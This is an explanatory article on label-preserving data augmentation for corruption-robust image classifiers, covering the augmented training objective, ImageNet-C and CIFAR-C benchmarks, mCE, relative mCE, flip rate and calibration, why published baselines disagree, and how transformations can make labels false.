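# Label-preserving data augmentation for image classifiers that withstand corruption and distribution shift

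## What augmentation, corruption and distribution shift mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these parameters using images that people have labelled. The trained network usually does well on new images that resemble its training examples, but it does much worse on images that are noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed, or that come from a different source.

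Data augmentation means randomly altering the training images so that the network learns from more varied examples. In label-preserving augmentation, each altered image keeps its original label, on the assumption that the label is still correct. For example, a photograph of a cat tilted by ten degrees still shows a cat. Engineers can also try to make a classifier more robust by changing the network's design, retraining parts of it, or cleaning up each image before classifying it. When Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tried a standard denoising filter in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, overall performance on degraded images got worse. Their tentative explanation is that the filter removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Augmentation has worked better, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant direction in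 the field.

### The training objective

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the classifier, whose output is a list of probabilities, one per class. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) turns the quality of that output into a single number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that f assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Ideally the average loss would be low over every image the classifier will ever meet. Nobody has those images, so training works with the n labelled examples at hand and minimises

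$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk. Training lowers it in small steps. Each step computes the loss on a batch of images (commonly 128) and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run may last 200 epochs.

This objective checks f only at n points. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) points out that a large network can therefore make the average small by memorising the examples, and cites a network with a million parameters trained on the 50,000 images of a standard dataset. Memorisation leaves the behaviour of f on a slightly different image largely uncontrolled.

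Augmentation changes the objective. The engineer picks a family T of random transformations. Each time training reaches the image x, the program draws a transformation t from T and substitutes t(x), while the label y stays as it was:

$$R_{\text{aug}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\ell\big(f(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

The symbol E stands for the average over random draws of t. Training approximates this average by making one new draw per image per epoch, so over 200 epochs the network receives about 200 versions of each image. If T contains only the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to the ordinary empirical risk. Zhang and colleagues treat augmentation as a case of an older idea, vicinal risk, in which a person describes a neighbourhood around each training example and the program samples from it. Their typical neighbourhood for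 a photograph consists of its mirror image, slight rotations and mild changes of scale. Adding Gaussian noise, a small independent random number at every pixel, defines another neighbourhood.

An operation is one elementary image change, such as rotating, posterizing (cutting the number of colour levels) or adding noise. Its magnitude is the strength at which training applies it, so rotations by 2 and by 15 degrees are the same operation at different magnitudes. Random cropping and left-right flipping are so common that they are called standard augmentation and count as the baseline. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, crop and flip in every experiment, including the runs they label "Baseline". The gain that a paper reports for a new method is therefore normally a gain over cropping and flipping, and it would look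 larger in a comparison with no augmentation at all.

The formula assumes that y is still the correct label for t(x), but nothing in it verifies this. The choice of T therefore depends on the dataset, and whoever makes it has to know which transformations preserve the labels. For example, mirroring an image of a dog preserves its label, but mirroring the letter "b" turns it into a "d".

### Networks and datasets

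A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, then more filters across the result, so that early layers respond to edges and textures and later layers to larger shapes. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the frame. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates every vector with a learned weighted average over all the others, an operation called self-attention. The transformer has very few built-in assumptions about layout, so it has to learn the spatial relations between patches from data.

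This difference affects how much data each kind needs. In 2020, vision transformers trained on about a million images without strong regularisation (constraints that discourage memorising) were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. They matched or overtook those networks when first trained on a much larger collection of 14 to 300 million images, a step called pretraining. Of the models that recur in this literature, AlexNet, ResNet, WideResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet are convolutional, and "ViT-B/16" is a vision transformer of the "Base" size, with 86 million parameters and patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

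Four datasets carry most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

The two CIFAR sets, which Krizhevsky built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, are labelled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The full ImageNet collection has some 14 million images, but "ImageNet" here means the subset that an annual competition has used since 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) also lists 100,000 official test images, but the organisers kept their labels secret. Researchers therefore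 usually report results on the 50,000 validation images, and often call these the ImageNet test set.

Training on the small datasets takes little compute, and many methods are first reported on them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and clean error is the share it misclassifies. But clean accuracy on these datasets no longer separates good classifiers from very good ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100 for a pretrained vision transformer with seven billion parameters and only a linear classifier added.

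### Three ways in which test images differ

A corruption is a change of image quality that leaves the object recognisable. Gaussian noise is an example, since a camera produces something like it in low light. Corruptions come at different strengths, and the standard benchmarks grade this severity from 1 to 5. Write f(x) = y when the classifier's most probable class is the correct one. Hendrycks and Dietterich then define corruption robustness as

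$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big],$$

the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over a set C of corruptions. The corruptions pay no attention to the classifier. They are simply the sort of thing that happens to pictures, and the measure concerns the average case. Ideally each corruption would count in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Nobody knows those frequencies in general, so in practice researchers usually give the types equal weight, and "robust accuracy" means the plain average over all types and severities in a benchmark.

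An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes against a particular model. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, uphill, and obtains a pattern δ that may be too faint for a person to notice and still changes the predicted class. Robustness here is a worst-case matter: the classifier passes on an image only if it answers correctly for every δ below a size limit b,

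$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_p < b\big).$$

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation, and the subscript p specifies which norm is used. In many papers, "robustness" refers only to adversarial robustness. A model can withstand adversarial perturbations and still do poorly on fog or blur, or the reverse, so a claim that a model is robust needs checking before it is applied to those corruptions.

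A natural distribution shift arises from how people collected the images rather than from programmed corruption. A classifier trained on photographs may, for instance, have to label sketches. DomainNet, a dataset that sorts labelled images by medium, can be used for such tests, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses its clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches alongside corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Less visible shifts are probably more common. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how ImageNet's candidate images came from search engines, using queries built from dictionary synonyms and translated into several languages. Paid workers then voted on whether each picture showed the object. The validation and test images were collected the same way and assigned to their sets at random. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence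 of how a classifier will perform on, for example, frames from a warehouse camera. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) lists further causes: data change over time, models encounter unforeseen situations, and curated data cover only a small part of what exists.

A drop in accuracy is also easier to explain under corruption than under natural shift. Each corrupted test image has a clean original, so any extra errors on the corrupted set must come from the corruption. A sketch of a dog has no matching photograph, so if accuracy falls on sketches, the cause could be the medium, the choice of objects, the labelling, or a combination of these.

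Augmentation lowers the average loss over T, the transformations chosen for training, but the user cares about accuracy on the corruptions C or on images from a source not yet seen. When T and C differ, no general theorem connects the two, so experiments must show whether training on T improves accuracy on C. Adding C to T does not solve the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks memorised the particular distortions they were trained on and failed on others, so that even networks trained on one kind of blur failed on other kinds.

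### How much accuracy is at stake

The best-known figures date from 2019, when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the error of modern classifiers rises from 22% on the usual ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C, a copy of those images with 15 types of corruption. They credit the numbers to Hendrycks and Dietterich, whose own tables report a scaled score instead of plain error. Undoing the scaling for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with a clean error of 23.9%, gives an average error of about 61% on the corrupted images, so the size of the increase is right, although the exact figures depend on the network. Error also varies widely with the type of corruption. By the same calculation, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 32% of images with altered brightness and about 77% of those with impulse noise, in which scattered pixels take on extreme values.

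Better accuracy on clean images had not prevented large increases in error on corrupted ones. The error rate of AlexNet, from 2012, rose by about 35 points, from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on corrupted ones. The much more accurate ResNet-50 had a rise of 37 points.

Results have improved since then, at least on small images. In 2019, four convolutional networks with standard augmentation averaged 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 44.4% on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted versions of the CIFAR test sets. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% and 74.9%, though they used different networks and drew on a pool of a million computer-generated training images, so the results are not directly comparable. On the corrupted version of TinyImageNet they reached 50.86%, which they present as the state of the art, but which means that roughly half of the images were still mislabeled.

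### Mixup and CutMix

Two popular methods look similar to label-preserving augmentation and work on a different principle. Both combine a pair of training images, A and B, and blend the labels as well. For this purpose a label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Mixup, the method of Zhang and colleagues, averages the two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B,$$

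where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result resembles a double exposure. CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cuts a rectangle out of A and fills it with the same region of B:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B.$$

Here M is a mask with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the rectangle covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. If a piece of a cat photograph covers 40% of a dog photograph, the label becomes 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. Cutout, an older related method, blanks out a region and leaves the label at 1.0 dog, so it is label-preserving.

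Mixup and CutMix serve here only as comparisons. In 2019, Yun and colleagues found that Mixup raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.4%, and CutMix raised it to 78.6%. They also reported that CutMix helps against corrupted inputs. But Hendrycks and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, measured an average error on CIFAR-10-C of 29.0% with standard augmentation, 23.5% with Mixup and 30.3% with CutMix. CutMix was slightly worse than standard augmentation on all four networks. Although the datasets differ, CutMix's larger gain on clean ImageNet photographs and lack of gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 images are reason enough not to infer robustness from clean accuracy.

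A method can fall between keeping labels and blending them. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) examines one that uses a single image but lowers the confidence of its label as the alteration gets stronger. As the title indicates, the benefit shrinks when training combines several augmentations.

### The order of the work

An engineer training a robust classifier does best to start by measuring a baseline with cropping and flipping, both on clean images and under corruption, so that later gains can be compared against it. The engineer then chooses operations that keep the labels true for the images in question, combines them, and sets their magnitudes without consulting the corruptions reserved for the final test. That test uses these held-out corruptions and, where possible, images from another source. Finally, the engineer decides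 whether the gain on poor images justifies any loss on clean ones. This depends largely on how often poor images will occur in use, which no benchmark measures.

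## Measuring robustness to corruptions

An engineer needs a fixed collection of degraded images to measure a baseline, because results from different photographs with different noise cannot be compared. The usual collection for ImageNet classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are the equivalents for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even with the same files, researchers train their networks, load the images and average the errors in different ways. As a result, some published ResNet-50 baselines have almost the same clean error but ImageNet-C scores more than five points apart.

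### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption, in four groups, and applied each type at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 corrupted copies of each image, or 3.75 million test images in total. The last column of the table gives the error of AlexNet, the baseline network, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5%.

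| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | low light | 88.6 |
| | Shot | the discrete nature of light | 89.4 |
| | Impulse | bit errors | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus | a picture out of focus | 82.0 |
| | Glass | a frosted window | 82.6 |
| | Motion | a camera moving quickly | 78.6 |
| | Zoom | a camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 86.7 |
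| | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7 |
| | Fog | fog | 81.9 |
| | Brightness | changing daylight | 56.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting that is too flat or too harsh | 85.3 |
| | Elastic | small regions stretched or squeezed | 64.6 |
| | Pixelate | an enlarged low-resolution image | 71.8 |
| | JPEG | lossy file compression | 60.7 |

The programs add random variation where possible, so each image has its own fog cloud, for example. The weakest severity may be hardly noticeable, while the strongest can severely degrade the image. The same severity level is not equally difficult across corruption types, as the gap between AlexNet's errors under brightness and under impulse noise shows.

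The benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. The benchmark also has four extra corruption types, one per group, for checking a model during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (stronger or weaker colours).

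Researchers have differed in how strictly they keep the test corruptions out of training. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images with Gaussian noise inside a randomly placed square, although Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. They also reported scores without the three noise types to check whether the benefit extended beyond noise. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a similar method in their AugMix paper but used uniform noise to avoid training on a test corruption.

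### Corruption error and mCE

Let Ē with the subscript c be the error of a classifier f on images with corruption c, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error, CE, divides this average by AlexNet's average on the same images:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. ResNet-50 has a CE of 66 under fog, so it makes 66% as many mistakes as AlexNet on foggy images. AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of these images, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 54%.

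The mean corruption error (mCE) is the unweighted average of the 15 CE values. For ResNet-50, Hendrycks and Dietterich list 80, 82 and 83 for the three kinds of noise; 75, 89, 78 and 80 for the blurs; 78, 75, 66 and 57 for the weather group; and 71, 85, 77 and 77 for the digital group. These values average 76.9, while the published figure is 76.7 because the individual entries are rounded.

The mCE divides the error on each corruption type by AlexNet's error because some corruptions are much harder than others. This also gives more weight to the types AlexNet handles better, so one percentage point of error under brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as far as one point under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even one with 100% error on every corruption. With that baseline, the mCE would be an ordinary average error.

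An mCE of 76.7 therefore does not mean that the network misclassifies 76.7% of the images, and an mCE can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network from the same comparison, has an mCE of 104.4. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give an mCE of about 129.

Papers differ in how they normalize errors. On the CIFAR test sets, Hendrycks and colleagues report the plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. Lopes and colleagues divide by the errors of their own baseline and still call the result mCE. Their WideResNet with standard augmentation therefore scores 1.000 on CIFAR-10-C, and Patch Gaussian lowers this to 0.797. A larger network in the same table also starts at 1.000, so readers cannot tell from these scores which of the two networks makes fewer mistakes.

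### Relative mCE

A classifier can have a low mCE because corruption does it little harm, or because it is accurate on everything. Relative mCE is an attempt to isolate the harm. It subtracts the clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)-E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})},$$

and then averages over the 15 types as before. The two measures can rank models in opposite order. Take two invented models, A and B, and suppose for simplicity that every corruption has the same effect on a given model and that AlexNet's errors are round numbers.

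| | Clean error | Error under corruption | Rise | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (rounded) | 45 | 80 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 40 | 75 | 114 |
| Model B | 40 | 64 | 24 | 80 | 69 |

Model A has a lower mCE, and model B has a much lower relative mCE. Model A is normally the better choice because it is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Relative mCE is more useful for diagnosis because it helps to separate a gain in robustness from a general gain in accuracy. It is a poor target on its own because a model can improve its score by getting worse on clean images. For example, a random guesser has a relative mCE of zero because its error rate is the same with and without corruption.

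Real networks show the same reversal on a smaller scale. From ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, mCE falls from 84.7 to 76.7, while relative mCE rises slightly, from 103.9 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness measured by relative mCE had hardly improved since AlexNet. ResNeXt-50 is an exception. Its clean error is only one point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6.

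Relative mCE exaggerates modest differences between models on mild corruptions, because it divides by the increase in AlexNet's error, which is small in those cases. JPEG compression, for example, raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points. It raises ResNet-50's error by about 23 points, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 132, even though it still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on those images.

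### Flip rate and calibration error

Average error does not measure whether a classifier's predictions stay stable across similar images. A classifier that changes its label between nearly identical frames from a slowly panning camera is of little use, even if it is often right. ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released alongside ImageNet-C, tests this stability. Each sequence in it starts from a validation image and runs for more than 30 frames, as one of ten perturbations changes the image by small amounts. In one kind of sequence, the image moves sideways by one pixel per frame.

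For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability under perturbation p is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted class changes:

$$\mathrm{FP}_p = \frac{D_p}{m(n-1)},$$

where D with the subscript p is the number of neighbouring pairs, counted over all the sequences, for which f gives two different answers, and m(n − 1) is the total number of neighbouring pairs. Noise sequences have no natural order in time, so there the comparison is between each noisy frame and the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate, mFR. When an object gradually changes size, for instance, ResNet-18 changes its answer between 15.6% of neighbouring frames and AlexNet between 23.5%, a flip rate of 66.

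This formula doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a flip rate of zero. The mFR is therefore meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure. It also doesn't always improve when the mCE does. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with training on artistically restyled images, the mCE improved from 68.4 to 64.9, but the mFR worsened from 37.4 to 38.9.

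Calibration is a further property that corruption tends to spoil. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 70%. To estimate the RMS (root mean square) calibration error, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the n test predictions by confidence and cut the list into groups of 100. For each group B they compare the share of correct answers, acc(B), with the average confidence, conf(B):

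$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big)^2}.$$

If a group of 100 answers has an average confidence of 90% but only 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. Because the gaps are squared, large ones count more heavily, and the result does not show whether the classifier was too confident or too cautious. Some researchers divide the confidence scale into 15 equal intervals instead of using groups of 100, which is another reason to check the method before comparing numbers.

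In the 2019 experiments, four networks trained with standard augmentation had an average calibration error of 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 23.0% on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix reduced these to 3.6% and 8.5%. Mixup, unusually, had a slightly higher error on clean images (13.9%) than on corrupted ones (11.4%). As with flip rate, a useless classifier can score well on calibration error, because random guessing with equally low confidence in every class is close to perfectly calibrated.

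### Why published scores disagree

Three papers from 2019 report an mCE, relative to AlexNet, for ResNet-50 with standard augmentation on the stored ImageNet-C files. Lopes and colleagues report 75.3, Hendrycks and Dietterich 76.7, and Hendrycks and colleagues 80.6. The networks perform almost equally well on ordinary photographs, with clean errors of 23.6%, 23.9% and 23.9%, respectively.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why their baseline is so much worse than the earlier one. Under noise their network is one or two points better than the network in the benchmark paper, and under zoom blur and pixelation the two are level. Most of the gap comes from fog (75 against 66), snow, brightness and contrast (eight points each), and defocus blur (seven). If their network were just less well trained, its scores would probably be worse by similar amounts across the corruptions, and its clean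 error would be higher too. A difference in the training recipe or image preparation is more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe cropping, mirroring and a learning rate that grows with the batch size, but this is not enough to identify the cause.

AugMix has a similar discrepancy, with a score of 68.4 in the paper and 65.3 for the trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues later released for download. Both networks trained for 180 epochs, so training length does not explain the difference. Their clean errors are nearly identical, at 22.4% and 22.5%. The download page describes its code as a re-implementation in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, so the two scores may well come from different programs.

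Each result is easier to interpret when compared with a plausible baseline. AutoAugment, which searches for good sequences of image operations, is a useful one because two groups each trained ResNet-50 with it for 180 epochs, after removing some operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

| Method and source | mCE with the method | mCE of the baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, in the paper | 68.4 | 80.6 | 15% |
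| AugMix, downloadable network | 65.3 | 76.7 | 15% |
| AutoAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues | 72.7 | 80.6 | 10% |
| AutoAugment, Lopes and colleagues | 67.4 | 75.3 | 10% |

The absolute scores for one method differ by three to five points, but the proportional improvement is almost the same. Two of the pairings are imperfect because the 76.7 comes from the benchmark paper, not the PyTorch code, and Lopes and colleagues trained their baseline for only 90 epochs. Even so, the similar proportional improvement suggests that much of the discrepancy comes from each group's training and testing set-up and is already present in the baselines.

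Comparing figures from different rows misstates the improvement. Comparing the AugMix paper's 68.4 with the benchmark paper's 76.7 gives an improvement of 8.3 points, while comparing the downloadable network's 65.3 with the AugMix experiments' baseline of 80.6 gives 15.3. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, a copy of the benchmark's project page, contains a leaderboard with this problem. It lists Patch Uniform, the variant with uniform noise, at 74.3 and the baseline at 76.7. The 74.3 comes from the AugMix experiments, so the gain was 6.3 points, not the 2.4 obtained from the leaderboard's figures. The maintainers warn about this in a note below the table, although they attribute the weaker baseline to Lopes and colleagues, whose paper has 75.3.

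A baseline figure copied from another paper can easily be off by more than the effect of the augmentation method being tested. Retraining the baseline with the same code, network, number of epochs and image preparation as the method avoids this problem.

### JPEG files and image preparation

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a test image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Researchers can instead run the corruption programs on clean images during the test and pass the results straight to the classifier. The maintainers of the benchmark strongly prefer the stored files because everyone then tests on the same random draws.

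The choice between stored and uncompressed images matters most for noise. On the stored files, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, a reduction of 5%. Lopes and colleagues also tested 12 of the corruptions without the extra compression, and the reduction was 13%. Without the noise types, the reductions are about 3.5% and 3%, so noise accounts for nearly all of the difference. This is likely because JPEG compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of pixel noise, so the noise in the stored files no longer resembles the noise in training. The two comparisons also differ in their divisors and in the number of corruptions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a method that trains on noise can look considerably better on uncompressed images.

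Smaller details, such as how images are resized, can also matter. The ImageNet-C files are already 224 × 224 pixels, the size that most of these networks expect. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used to enlarge them to 256 × 256 and then crop the centre, as one would with ordinary photographs. When they removed this unnecessary step in May 2022, the top two ImageNet entries changed places.

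### What an average can hide

Two methods with the same mCE may suit different uses. The AugMix paper provides an example with MaxBlur pooling, which smooths the network's internal signals, and Stylized ImageNet, which adds artistically restyled images to the training set. The table gives that paper's corruption errors for ResNet-50.

| Method | Clean error (%) | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Fog | Brightness | Pixelate | mCE |
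|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 23.9 | 79 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 77 | 80.6 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0 | 73 | 77 | 63 | 56 | 71 | 73.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 69 | 82 | 69 | 65 | 64 | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 69 | 81 | 64 | 56 | 57 | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 58 | 69 | 68.4 |

MaxBlur pooling and Stylized ImageNet differ by only a tenth of a point on average, but MaxBlur pooling is clearly better in fog and changing light, and Stylized ImageNet is clearly better on pixelated images. Stylized ImageNet also does slightly worse than standard augmentation under zoom blur and lowers clean accuracy by more than three points. AugMix has the best average of the five, but AutoAugment does better on fog, brightness and, by a wide margin, pixelation. For someone building a classifier for a roadside camera, the fog and snow columns are more useful than the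 mCE.

The effect can be much larger. Croce and colleagues compare a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with three networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations. On 1,000 images with fog at severity 5, the normal network classifies 74.4% correctly, while the other three classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. But Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

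### Mean robust accuracy and the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench reports mean robust accuracy, which is not divided by AlexNet's errors, so a score of 60% means that the classifier was right on 60% of the corrupted images. Siedel and colleagues used the same measure for their December 2025 results. AlexNet's errors in the first table average 78.9%, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 21.1%, and RobustBench lists 21.12%. Converting another network's mCE to robust accuracy requires all 15 of its corruption errors.

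These models lead the corruption rankings in RobustBench's tables of downloadable models, whose newest entries are from 2024. The full online leaderboard includes a few more models.

| Test set | Leading entry | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-18-2, Diffenderfer (2021) | 96.56 | 92.78 |
| CIFAR-100-C | WideResNet-18-2, Diffenderfer (2021) | 79.93 | 71.08 |
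| ImageNet-C | DeiT-Base, Tian (2022) | 81.38 | 67.55 |

Some published results are better. Those of Siedel and colleagues, for example, are almost one point higher on CIFAR-10-C and almost four points higher on CIFAR-100-C. The ImageNet table also gives accuracy on ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout. Croce and colleagues still rank the entries by ImageNet-C, but they added ImageNet-3DCC partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. The same concern motivated later test sets such as ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C.

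Ranking first on such a list is weak evidence for an augmentation method, because the entries differ in both network and training. DeiT-Base is a vision transformer, while most of the entries below it are convolutional networks. Comparing entries that use the same network is more informative. Among the ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-C, standard training reaches 39.48% accuracy, AugMix reaches 49.33%, and the best entry, NoisyMix, a 2022 method that combines several augmentations with noise, reaches 53.28%. Their clean accuracies are all between 76.7% and 77.4%, so a general gain in accuracy can explain very little of the improvement.

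## Choosing transformations that keep the label true

After measuring a baseline, the engineer chooses the family T of transformations. A poor choice fills the training set with falsely labelled examples. Write f*(x) for the correct label of an image x. The label-preservation assumption is

$$f^*(t(x)) = f^*(x)\quad\text{for every training image } x \text{ and every } t \in T.$$

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, derive what follows when the assumption fails. They write the labels as vectors, use squared error, and consider the quantity

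$$B=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\big\|y_i-f^*(t(x_i))\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

which is zero exactly when the transformations preserve every label. Suppose that B is positive and that the network is large enough to fit the augmented training set perfectly. Its output for t(x) then equals y on all of these images, although the correct answer for some of them is different. Longer training cannot remove this error, because the network has fitted the labels it received.

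When a transformation makes the label false, the damage depends on what the altered image looks like. If it resembles a member of another class, the network learns to misclassify that class. If it shows no recognisable object, such as a patch of lawn labelled "dog", the network learns to make confident predictions without evidence.

### One operation, different tasks

Mirroring is safe for images of animals but spoils digits and letters. A mirrored 3, for example, is not a digit. In X-rays, a mirrored left hand looks like a right hand, so if a program flips half of its training images at random, a classifier trained on them can do no better than chance at telling left hands from right.

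Changing the colour of a car is normally harmless because cars come in many colours, but colour may be what separates one bird species from another. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this in the appendix of the AugMix paper with a bird whose class may change when a program swaps the picture's colour distribution for another. They call this manifold intrusion, a term they take from earlier work on Mixup. The "manifold" is the set of realistic images among all possible pixel arrays, and intrusion occurs when an altered image falls among the real images of another class but keeps its old label. The same colour change would be safe if all birds shared the single label "bird", so whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the list of classes as well as the picture.

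Cropping can remove the labelled object. ImageNet has the classes "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the flat graduation cap), and many photographs show both. A tight crop of a picture labelled "academic gown" may contain only the cap.

### Why magnitude matters and the average misleads

A 6 is still a 6 when rotated by 10 degrees but becomes a 9 at 180 degrees, and the label becomes gradually less certain between these angles. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* cites a study that found a similar pattern in human vision, where people stay accurate when an object is mildly to moderately covered, but their accuracy falls towards chance as more of it is hidden.

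Let q with the subscript k be the share of images in class k whose label is no longer correct at magnitude m. With K classes of equal size, the average share is

$$\bar q(m)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(m).$$

If an operation makes the label wrong for 40% of the images in 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and for none in the other 950, the average share of wrong labels across all classes is only 2%, which looks tolerable.

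Balestriero and colleagues found this kind of spread when they gave six popular pretrained networks crops of different sizes and measured how often each network still recognised the class. On average, accuracy fell only when the crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. Cutout and random colour changes produced the same trend, and largely the same classes were fragile across all six networks. However, a network's accuracy is an imperfect measure of label preservation, because the network may recognise a class from a patch of background that a person couldn't identify it from, particularly if it trained on such patches.

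Image-similarity formulas can't reliably replace human judgement either. The label-smoothing study tried five of them on 500 image pairs at each magnitude, and none tracked human or model accuracy consistently across operations. The study also lacked suitable human data for posterizing, solarizing (inverting the bright pixels), and changing sharpness or colour saturation.

Lowering the label's confidence as the transformation gets stronger worked when training used a single operation, such as blanking out a rectangle, but not with TrivialAugment, which picks one operation at random for each image and often applies it strongly. With TrivialAugment, no version of the method improved on ordinary labels by more than the variation between runs, and the version that lowered confidence towards chance reduced robust accuracy on TinyImageNet from 31.0% to 26.4%. Softer labels therefore don't justify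 keeping transformations strong enough to destroy the object.

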